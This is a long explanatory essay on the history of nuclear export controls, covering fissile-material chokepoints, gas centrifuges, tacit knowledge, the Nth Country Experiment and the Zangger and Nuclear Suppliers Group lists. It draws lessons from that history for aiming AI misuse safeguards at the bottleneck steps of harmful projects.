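# Nuclear export controls on chokepoint items and what they suggest for AI safeguards aimed at bottleneck steps

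## What a chokepoint control is, and which steps to a nuclear weapon are hard

Nuclear export controls are the laws and agreements governments use to restrict the sale of materials, equipment and know-how that could help another country make nuclear weapons. They have never covered everything a weapons programme uses, since much of that is ordinary industrial equipment and the basic physics is widely known. Over time governments concentrated on chokepoints, which are items, suppliers or skills that a project needs and can't easily replace, and that someone else can withhold. For nuclear weapons the main one is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium whose chain reaction powers the weapon, along with the equipment that makes it.

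AI developers, and the governments that regulate them, now have a similar problem. A system that answers questions about biology or computer security can help people who mean harm along with everyone else. AI safeguards are measures to stop people from using an AI system for serious harm, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access checks. The more broadly developers apply these safeguards, the more legitimate work they obstruct, so it would be useful to know whether they can be limited to the few steps of a harmful project where help matters most. Governments have tried something like this with nuclear technology for about eighty years.

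### The stages of a weapons programme

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material, design a device, make and assemble the parts, and find a way to deliver the weapon. Analysts usually consider obtaining the material the hardest step. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) says so in its opening line. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study for Congress by the US Office of Technology Assessment, reached the same view after weighing cost, resources and the risk of discovery. It estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and that a larger clandestine programme would cost 10 to 50 times as much, with no assurance of success. It also estimated that a large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million.

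A nuclear device also produces no explosive yield without a minimum quantity of fissile material, and a state with half that quantity has no weapon. By contrast, chemical and biological weapons do harm roughly in proportion to the amount of agent, so a programme that half succeeds still has something to use.

The other stages are easier. Much detailed design information remains classified, but the Office of Technology Assessment expected a dedicated state to reconstruct a good deal of it with enough time and money. Delivery doesn't need to be very accurate because the warhead is so destructive.

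Lighter work can still be hard, as the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, learned. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh, writing in The Independent, recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

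### Enrichment and the gas centrifuge

A state makes plutonium in a reactor and must then separate it chemically from the used fuel. Uranium must instead be enriched, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Power reactors run on fuel of about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uranium enrichment*. The US Department of Energy counts anything above 20 per cent as highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent.

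The two forms are chemically identical, so a plant has to sort them by their small difference in weight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* explains that a gas centrifuge does this by spinning a gaseous uranium compound in a cylinder at high speed, so that the heavier molecules move towards the wall and the lighter ones collect near the centre. The stream from the centre is only slightly richer in uranium-235, so engineers link many centrifuges into a cascade, in which each passes its richer gas forward to the next and its poorer gas back.

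This process is not specific to weapons. Wood and colleagues calculate that a plant sized to fuel a single commercial reactor could instead produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, and could begin the switch within days. Such plants are also inconspicuous, drawing about as much power per square metre as a food-service business. Older gaseous-diffusion plants drew about sixty times more. Specialists disagree about how hard it is to build a centrifuge.

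Once a state has centrifuges running, the hardest stage may no longer be the slowest. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives separate estimates for producing weapons-grade uranium and for turning it into a device. A State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran would need as little as one week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. A month later, the department estimated that turning the uranium into a device would take about a year. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said "several months" in 2023. These figures predate the American and Israeli strikes of 2025 and 2026, and the current timeline is unclear. They also measure time remaining, not difficulty. By 2022 Iran had worked on centrifuges for some thirty-five years, and it had already done most of the enrichment work in building up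 a large stock of partly enriched uranium. Still, a control designed for a country with no centrifuges would have targeted the wrong step for Iran in 2022.

### What an export licence does

Governments control nuclear chokepoints largely through export licences. A licence is a government document that permits one specific export transaction, which can be a shipment of goods or a transfer of technology. About 95 per cent of items exported from the United States need no licence, according to the US International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. For the rest, the Bureau of Industry and Security, one of the main American licensing agencies, tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

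The last question matters most for dual-use items, such as many machine tools, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also serve a weapons programme. For items more specific to the nuclear industry, supplier governments drew up trigger lists, so called because selling a listed item triggers a requirement that the buyer accept international inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs these inspections and the accounting that goes with them, which together are called IAEA safeguards. The inspectors' job is to detect misuse early enough for governments to respond, and they cannot withhold an item as a licensing officer can.

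### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Officials can stop goods at a port more easily than they can stop knowledge from spreading, and how much this matters depends on whether the knowledge is explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge can be written down and passed on in documents. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice or from practitioners, which documents do not fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge is so important to bomb design that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

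The second US weapons laboratory, founded by the government at Livermore in 1952, is often cited as evidence that weapons design depends on experience. Its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, takes this to show how little documents can do without experience. But Dennis also reports that the Livermore group was deliberately trying designs and materials unlike those of Los Alamos, so novelty alone might explain some of the trouble.

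Engineers in Iran's centrifuge programme had the materials and plenty of information, yet many of their machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) traces the fault to a small detail of how technicians handled the parts during assembly. The engineers found it by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks, which was a delay but not a barrier. Dennis similarly concludes that whole programmes without tacit knowledge fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but do not stop.

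The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it. States can also acquire skill by sending young scientists abroad to train, often under a civilian energy programme, and bringing them home. Carrigan finds this pattern in almost every successful nuclear state, and finds that states rarely recruited foreign weapons scientists for any significant part of the work. Tacit knowledge can therefore be a chokepoint only while someone can refuse to provide the training.

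### Uplift and the bottleneck step

AI safeguards might withhold assistance, whose effect is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful project when they use an AI system rather than only the other resources available to them. A model that just repeats a library book therefore provides little uplift. One developer's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts only "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, but the review criticizes the developer for not saying how much uplift is material. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that experiments do not always find.

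*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes expressing uplift as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. A ratio of 1.0 means no effect, and 5.0 means a fivefold gain. If the person could not have done the task unaided, the ratio is infinite, so readers also need the absolute change.

A bottleneck step is the step in a project where most attempts fail or stall, so help there changes the outcome most. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses the term similarly, for a stage of an attack that presents significant hurdles to the attacker and so gives the defender more opportunity to disrupt it. To see why help matters most at the bottleneck, suppose a project has three steps and needs all of them. Its chance of success is the product of the three steps' chances, each taken assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

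| Invented case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole project | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | about 4% | 1.0 |
| Both easy steps become certain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 5% | about 1.2 |
| Help at the hard step only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | about 20% | 5.0 |

Perfect assistance with two of the three steps barely changes the overall chance of success. Partial assistance that raises the third step's chance from 0.05 to 0.25 makes overall success five times as likely, even though that step still fails three times in four. The overall chance is the product of the three steps' chances, so multiplying any one of them by some amount multiplies the whole by the same amount. The steps differ in how much they can improve. A step at 0.9 can improve by a factor of at most about 1.1, while a step at 0.05 can improve by a factor of up to 20.

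Real projects are more complicated than this. Doing an early step badly can make later steps harder, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that a model with only success and failure at each step misses such effects. Multiplying the chances of success at each step can also give an estimate that is far off. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this for the phases of one kind of cyberattack and gets a success rate of 0.084, while its other estimate, from test evidence on complete attacks, is 0.60. The paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question. Repeated attempts also raise the odds. Ten independent tries at a step with a 5 per cent chance of success give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, so a bottleneck may only delay a patient state with money.

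### The substitution rule

The arithmetic shows why help at the hard step is dangerous, but not why a government should put its controls there. Halving the chance of success at any step, easy or hard, would halve the chance of the whole project. Controls belong at the hard step because they can do little to stop an adversary at an easy one. A step is usually easy because there are many ways to do it, so an adversary who loses one way can use another. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1993 that steps that are hard to master without outside help are good targets for control, while steps that rest on widely available know-how and equipment are poor ones.

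A control generally costs an adversary no more than the cheapest way around it, whether that is buying from another seller, making the item at home (indigenous production) or changing the design. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a component costs $1 million from the usual supplier, $3 million from a second seller, $15 million if engineers redesign the plant to do without it, and $40 million to make at home. Banning sales by the first supplier adds $2 million to the adversary's cost. If the second seller joins the ban, redesign becomes the cheapest option and the added cost rises to $14 million. Making home production harder would not raise it further. These prices should also account for delay and the risk of discovery.

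Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War shows both the rule and its limits. Iraq pursued several enrichment methods, including electromagnetic separation, an old technique. A state can build the equipment for it from available multi-purpose parts, unlike the equipment for other methods, and Western intelligence agencies did not detect Iraq's work on it before the war. But it was a poor alternative for making weapons material in quantity. Dennis notes that after a year of running such machines the wartime United States had enough uranium-235 for a single bomb, and he doubts that Iraq could ever have become a major producer this way. Iraq also spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal programme because it wanted secrecy, duplicate facilities and a sizeable arsenal. The rule sets a ceiling on what a control costs an adversary who knows the alternatives and picks well, but real adversaries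 may pay more.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought that buying fissile material on the black market could be many times cheaper than producing it. If so, even the strictest controls on enrichment equipment can be no more effective than the protection of existing stocks against theft. In 1993 the office had no reliable evidence that militarily significant quantities had been smuggled out of the former Soviet Union.

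### Five tests for a chokepoint

The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement have written their own criteria for selecting items for its *Control Lists*, which cover arms and dual-use goods. The five tests here were devised for this reference to assess both nuclear items and AI assistance.

1. **The item is necessary.** Supercomputers failed this test. The Office of Technology Assessment found that first-generation weapons could be designed without them, so strict limits on their export would have mattered little beside limits on the technology for making fissile material.
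2. **It is hard to replace.** By the substitution rule, the question is how much worse the next-best route is, in money, time and exposure.
3. **Few sell it.** Every additional seller is another government or firm that has to agree to refuse. Equipment for making known biological agents was already on general commercial sale in 1993.
4. **Officials can distinguish the request from civilian demand.** Chemical plants do badly here. Civilian ones outnumber nuclear facilities by hundreds to one, and their equipment does not reliably reveal what they are for.
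5. **Attempts to get it are visible.** Making fissile material offers the best chance of catching a secret nuclear programme, although a large part of Iraq's went unnoticed.

Fissile material does well on all five tests. The gas centrifuge is a more doubtful case, because any state can legitimately want one to make reactor fuel, and a finished plant is hard to see. It also does worse on the third test than it once did. Wood and colleagues observe that few people noticed how weak inspection was at centrifuge plants while only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had the technology.

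## From guarding knowledge to guarding material, 1945–1967

The United States first relied on secrecy to keep other countries from making nuclear weapons, and officials began by deciding what to publish. In August 1945, within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report showed scientists what they could discuss in public and, by omission, what they could not. Smyth disclosed that the project had produced two fissile materials, plutonium and uranium-235. He wrote little about the plutonium bomb, and Dennis counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets.

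Even the guarded Smyth Report revealed useful information. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a high-school physics teacher in the Midwest had reportedly used it by 1946 to calculate the size of an atomic bomb. For a rival government, it was more valuable to learn which methods had worked. The Americans had pursued several routes at once because they couldn't tell which would succeed. Soviet planners could safely put plutonium first and treat uranium separation as less urgent, because they had the report and a description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who spied for them while working at Los Alamos.

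Congress wrote secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a new category of information, restricted data, which covered the manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to generate power. Officials normally have to classify a document to make it secret, but restricted data is secret automatically. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research organisation that publishes declassified documents, explains that weapon design information is "born classified", so a physicist working alone can produce a state secret.

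The act also ended collaboration with Britain, an ally whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Britain started its own bomb project in 1947. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. Neither case is a fair test of the act, since British scientists had helped produce the bomb's design and Soviet agents had obtained it before Congress passed the act.

### Atoms for Peace

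Restricted data included power generation, so the law kept information about reactors for electricity secret along with information about bombs. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations what became known as Atoms for Peace, a programme under which the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for research, medicine and power. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 to allow this. At a conference in Geneva the following year, American, Soviet and other scientists presented a great deal of reactor research that had been secret, though the details of weapons and enrichment remained so.

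Governments had drawn this line by intended use, but civilian and military uses relied on much of the same technology. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, and a country that learns to run one learns much that a weapons programme needs. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Atoms for Peace and its Soviet equivalent unintentionally spread the means to build a weapon.

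Atoms for Peace also trained people. In the early 1960s South Africa sent students abroad for postgraduate training, a few of them to foreign nuclear facilities under the programme. Carrigan reports that five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and that at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. The trainees' hosts mostly kept them to peaceful work, but they learned from practitioners, some of them Manhattan Project veterans, at a time when the US government was guarding documents on weapons. South Africa later built a small nuclear arsenal, which it dismantled in the early 1990s.

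### The gas centrifuge tests secrecy

Enrichment was easier to restrict while it required gaseous diffusion, the method the United States had adopted during the war. Diffusion plants were so huge and expensive that few countries could have used information about them anyway. The gas centrifuge was expected to do the same job cheaply in a much smaller building.

American officials first approached the gas centrifuge by trying to control sales of the equipment. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from West Germany for its nuclear programme, and they ruled against the purchase as contrary to US interests, as Burr recounts in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. Brazil seems to have stayed interested, since an American review of foreign centrifuge work ten years later still had a separate entry on Brazil.

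Knowledge of a better centrifuge reached the West through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist. As a Soviet prisoner after the war, he had worked on centrifuges with other captured specialists at a laboratory on the Black Sea. He was released in 1956 and soon discovered that Western researchers were behind. From 1958 he rebuilt the Soviet machine from memory at the University of Virginia, with money from the Atomic Energy Commission, and he described the work in a 1960 report. The Soviet authorities had kept their documents secret well enough, but their controls did not cover what a released specialist could remember.

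Alarm in Washington grew while Zippe was still at work. In December 1959 C. L. Marshall, the commission's director of classification, argued in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* that centrifuge designs had to be secret, because he feared giving an "unfriendly nation" a way to separate isotopes with little energy. The commission's studies warned that a secret plant for highly enriched uranium would "not be too difficult" to build, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Officials worried especially about China. In 1960 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their centrifuge work. American arms control specialists recognised that classification could not stop the technology from spreading, but secrecy remained central to the policy.

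By then Zippe's report was already public. Carrigan notes that its specifications helped Iraqi scientists with their own centrifuges decades later. Classification could protect improvements made after 1960, but not the information already in the report.

Analysts at Oak Ridge, the site of the American gaseous diffusion plant, examined how much those improvements mattered, among other questions. Their secret study, *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), replaced versions from 1960 and 1962. The "Nth power" was whichever country might next acquire the bomb. The analysts sorted countries into three groups by technical skill and industrial activity, then estimated what each group would need for a small centrifuge plant. R. Scott Kemp later drew on such studies to judge how well centrifuge controls worked.

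| Group of countries | Outside help needed for a small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|
| Advanced industry and high technical skill | None |
| Limited industry | Import of some hardware and auxiliary equipment |
| Little industry and few technical skills | Purchase of finished centrifuges and almost all other equipment, plus foreign advisers |

Levin and colleagues judged a small plant feasible for all the countries they considered. A plant able to supply at least one weapon a year would cost about $43.5 million to build and $4.5 million a year to run. That was a heavy burden for a poor country, though they expected better machines to cut costs by as much as 75 per cent. These were projections from American requirements, adjusted for the industry of each group of countries, and no country had yet tried to build one.

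The study helps separate the effects of secrecy from those of trade controls. An export ban could not stop the first group, which needed no imports, but it might stop the third, which would have to buy nearly everything. Secrecy affected the first two groups more, by determining whether they would choose centrifuges at all. The analysts thought a moderately industrial country that wanted a few bombs quickly and quietly would do better to make plutonium, because information about reactors was already in the open literature. The declassification that followed Atoms for Peace had made the plutonium route more certain than the centrifuge route.

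Levin and colleagues therefore called continued classification, together with export control of advanced centrifuges and critical components, "highly desirable". They predicted that declassification would enable more countries to take this route and shorten the time they needed. They thought a small plant would be easy to hide, but that safeguards with adequate inspection would probably rule out a secret operation in a country without its own uranium ore.

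### The Nth Country Experiment

The centrifuge studies concerned the production of fissile material. In the same year, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore began to examine the other part of the secret, weapon design. Its managers wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and were limited to unclassified information could produce a credible design. The yield had to be "militarily significant", and a small number of the weapons had to be enough to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations."

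Livermore started in the spring of 1964 with two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular post at the laboratory. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical support. They had security clearances only because the law would make whatever they invented secret, and they were expected to avoid classified material. A committee monitored them and communicated with them only in writing, because its members worried that a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression in conversation might tell the physicists they were on the right track.

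Dobson and Selden later said they started with the library subject catalogue and moved on to articles, books and reports. They knew that a bomb could be built, which the first Los Alamos scientists had not, and they had twenty years of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. They chose the plutonium bomb, the harder of the two kinds used in 1945, and acknowledged that they could have finished a uranium design much sooner. Plutonium had advantages for a country planning a larger arsenal, but they also admitted that they found it more challenging and appealing.

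The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The team finished a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, after three person-years of work by the laboratory's count. In April 1967 they put the finished design through a hypothetical test. The weapon would have been too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or a truck could have carried it. Its designers considered it credible without a real explosion, though they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

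The government has withheld most of the technical assessment, so it is harder to establish whether the design would have worked. James Frank, the veteran Livermore designer who edited the final report, told government audiences that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. Dobson recalled many years later that Frank told the physicists their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. A State Department notice also described "a workable nuclear weapons design".

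Two other reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were less impressed. Livermore's detailed calculations, made with computer programs the team did not have, differed from some of the team's numbers. Eby and Germain thought the open literature had given the physicists too little firm information to justify confidence in their expected yield. They also questioned the choice of plutonium, since a real government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem. The historian Alex Wellerstein relied on the report containing these criticisms and concluded in 2012 that nothing in it implied anyone except the young physicists expected the bomb to work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, on similar evidence, called the outcome undetermined.

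The documents the National Security Archive released in 2025 make that position hard to defend, since Frank's briefing plainly counts the experiment as a success. But Eby and Germain's criticism does not depend on the design being a failure. A design can be sound even if its designers have no good reason to believe it is, and a government without experienced reviewers of its own would not know whether its design was sound. Such a government might want a test explosion, which uses up fissile material and reveals the programme.

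The physicists were not ordinary either. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* presents them as chosen for their ignorance of the subject, and they did lack knowledge of weapons. But when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore was strict in selecting its postdoctoral researchers, and Frank placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

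The experiment also left out most of a weapons programme. The team produced no fissile material and did not build the device, although a machine shop could reportedly have worked from the drawings. They assumed that their country had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. An appendix to the report, which roughly estimated the cost of what they had assumed, identified plutonium production as the major expense, with about $60 million for the reactor and processing plants and some $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. Three people working part-time had done the design, so even on the experiment's own figures, a country that had the design had done only a small part of the work.

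### The case for tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence for tacit knowledge, some of it from Los Alamos, seems at first to contradict the experiment. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that "three experienced men" and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had underestimated the engineering, and the laboratory had also taken on the purification of plutonium.

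They also interviewed American weapons designers, who by then used large computer programs. The designers said that the programs left out important physics and that experienced people had to judge when to trust them. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook and given up because it was "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

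Countries that tried to copy a bomb provide stronger evidence, because they already had the explicit knowledge. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support and a detailed diagram and description of the Nagasaki weapon from Fuchs, yet they took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, had to justify his initial request for 70 people, and he eventually needed several times that number. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. Britain still took five years, employed over 1,000 non-industrial staff on weapons alone by 1952, and ended up with a different design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and needed several years to master it.

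These durations are weaker evidence than they appear. In every case in the record except Livermore, the country had to produce its own fissile material while it designed its weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Britain's programme was also short of resources, and other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff to it. MacKenzie also concedes that, as far as anyone knows, every country after the United States succeeded in its first test, which is not what one would expect if design skill were so local and so hard to rebuild.

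The interviews have a weakness too. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and one of their arguments against it was that written knowledge is not enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that designers who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. But most of the people they interviewed had worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error. A cruder, larger bomb tolerates more error, and in their newspaper account, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might assemble one reasonably quickly.

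Later writers have kept the idea but claimed less for it. Dennis holds that missing skill slows a programme without stopping it, and values the delay mainly for the time it gives diplomats and intelligence agencies. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several requirements for lasting disarmament, along with dismantling the materials and institutions of a weapons complex.

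Given these limits, the two bodies of evidence are more consistent than they first seem. Oppenheimer's estimate covered only the theoretical problems, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that it was not far wrong, at least once people knew a solution existed. The 3,000 staff were needed to turn theory into working parts. The Soviet and British programmes had their worst trouble at this stage, which Dobson and Selden never reached. Introducing a briefing on the experiment, Frank cited the widespread post-war belief that some secret of the bomb could pass to another country on "a few pieces of paper." He granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but argued that transferring understanding was much harder.

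### Controlling information and controlling things

If the experiment's finding about design is correct, secrecy offers little lasting protection for a basic weapon. The government could classify the physicists' report but not the library they had used. It still withholds their bibliography, so a newcomer would at least have to repeat the search. Enforcing secrecy can even make matters worse. In 1979 the Department of Energy went to court to stop The Progressive, an American magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed, and MacKenzie observes that it drew attention to the article and came close to officially confirming parts of it.

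The tacit-knowledge argument also weakens the case for information control, since a stolen blueprint is less useful to a country that lacks the hands-on skill to use it. Stolen and published information still helped, however. Fuchs's material and the Smyth Report helped Soviet scientists avoid expensive alternatives, and Levin and colleagues expected published centrifuge research to save other countries years. Secrecy seems to have been most useful for technology that was still improving, where each year of classified work left outsiders further behind, and much less useful for a basic bomb design finished in 1945.

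Both sides give stronger support to controls on fissile material. In the experiment, nearly all the money went to plutonium. In the real programmes, production was so much larger than design that governments had no reason to economise on designers, and MacKenzie points out that someone who bought ready-made material might try a much quicker and cruder route. Losing control of the material would therefore remove the most expensive step and much of the delay that the need for skill causes elsewhere.

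The implications for equipment are less obvious, because a machine can replace some of the skill that its user would otherwise have to learn. A government that refuses to sell the machine is therefore also withholding skill. Iraq bought a great deal of specialised equipment before 1991, which spared its engineers much of the work that the Soviet and British teams had done for themselves, but inspectors found that its main weakness was still a shortage of skilled people. Governments had no comparable control on training, and the same ones that classified centrifuge drawings in 1960 were inviting foreign scientists into their reactor laboratories.

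## The first nuclear control lists, 1968–1990

Governments began to agree on common export rules through the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in March 1970. Members that already had nuclear weapons promised not to help other countries get them. The other members promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept IAEA safeguards on their civilian nuclear material.

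Article III.2 forbids a member to supply two kinds of goods to any state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved. The first is nuclear material itself, from natural uranium to plutonium, and the second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce plutonium or enriched uranium. The treaty does not define that phrase, as the Zangger Committee (2026) notes in a working paper. A firm that made pumps for reactors couldn't tell from the treaty whether its customer had to accept inspection, and a government that read the phrase strictly risked losing its firms' orders to countries that read it loosely.

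### The Zangger Committee's list

Fifteen supplier states began meeting informally in Vienna in 1971, chaired by Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they wanted to define the phrase and to agree on conditions of supply "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Shared conditions mattered because no exporter wanted to be the only one asking for inspections.

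The members answered with a list instead of a general definition. It covered nuclear material, complete reactors and some of their main parts, certain materials used in reactors, and plants or equipment for making fuel, enriching uranium and reprocessing (chemically separating plutonium from used fuel). An annex described the items in more detail. Exporters then knew which kinds of goods to check, but because many of the descriptions repeat the treaty's phrase, they still had to judge the purpose of a particular item. For example, a steel vessel is on the list if its maker designed it to hold a reactor core, but a similar vessel for a chemical works is not.

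The treaty's wording also limited what the members could add. When they extended the list to plants for making heavy water, which some reactors use, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected that Article III.2 did not cover such plants and that listing them would in effect amend the treaty. According to the committee's official history, reprinted in MCIS CNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2010), the three agreed to control the plants anyway, under a separate arrangement among suppliers.

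None of this was binding in international law. Each government declared that it would apply the list through its own export laws, and it kept the right to control other items. The members had settled the contents by 1972, but the IAEA did not circulate the list until September 1974. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, attributes the two-year delay in publication to the Soviet Union's slowness in taking part.

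### A trigger-list export, step by step

Suppose a firm in a member country wanted to sell a reactor pressure vessel to a country outside the NPT. Under the committee's rules, the sale would go roughly as follows.

1. The firm compares the vessel with the list and finds that it is a listed item.
2. It applies to its own government for an export licence. The committee has no licensing powers.
3. The government requires the buyer's country to accept IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material that the reactor will use or produce. It has to satisfy itself that an agreement with the agency will cover this before it authorises the export.
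4. The buyer's government gives an assurance that none of this material will go into nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive.
5. It also gives an assurance about retransfer: it will not pass the vessel on to another non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards too.

Each April, exporting governments reported their sales or licences to the other members in a confidential return. The procedure applied to buyers outside the NPT because the treaty's members without nuclear weapons had already accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material.

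A buyer that agreed to these terms could buy the vessel, so the list withheld goods only from countries that refused inspection. Inspections covered only the facility the goods were supplied for, so a country outside the treaty could put an imported reactor under safeguards and build another itself without any.

### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device in what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. Canada had attached no IAEA safeguards to the reactor, partly because the two governments agreed on the transfer before the agency existed (Stewart, 2025, *Finally a functional regime*). The trigger list was not yet in force and the sale was nearly two decades old, so the test was not a failure of the list. But it showed that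 a country could get plutonium for an explosive from equipment it had bought for research.

India's 1974 nuclear test also took Washington by surprise. A post-mortem in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* found that American intelligence producers had each assumed someone else was responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions. A month after the explosion, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on supplies to India had also been "lousy".

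American officials had already identified two weaknesses in the Zangger rules, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). In March 1974, two months before India's test, a government committee pointed out that the list covered goods but not technology, such as designs for an enrichment plant. It also worried about France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT. If French firms sold listed items without safeguards, other suppliers might abandon the rules to stay competitive. The committee proposed talks among the suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the idea lacked high-level support until India's test.

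Kissinger chose a small, discreet meeting of the main suppliers over a large public conference. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union agreed to come, but West Germany would attend only if France did. French officials feared that they would seem to be joining a cartel of nuclear "haves", and persuading them took months of private talks. Kissinger eventually promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential, and not apply its decisions to contracts already signed. Seven governments, including Japan's, met in London in April 1975. They became known as the London Club and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

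They agreed on guidelines that November and added eight more members over the next two years. In February 1978 the IAEA published the guidelines as the *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). The guidelines incorporated the Zangger list and went beyond it in several ways.

| Subject | Zangger Committee rules | Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
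| Buyers covered | Non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT | Any non-nuclear-weapon state |
| What requires safeguards | Listed materials and equipment | Also technology for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, and plants copied from it |
| Guarding against theft | No condition | Agreed levels of physical protection |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Same terms as other listed items | "Restraint" in supply, and the supplier's consent before a plant enriches uranium above 20 per cent |
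| Retransfer | Next buyer accepts safeguards | Also the supplier's consent for the most sensitive items |

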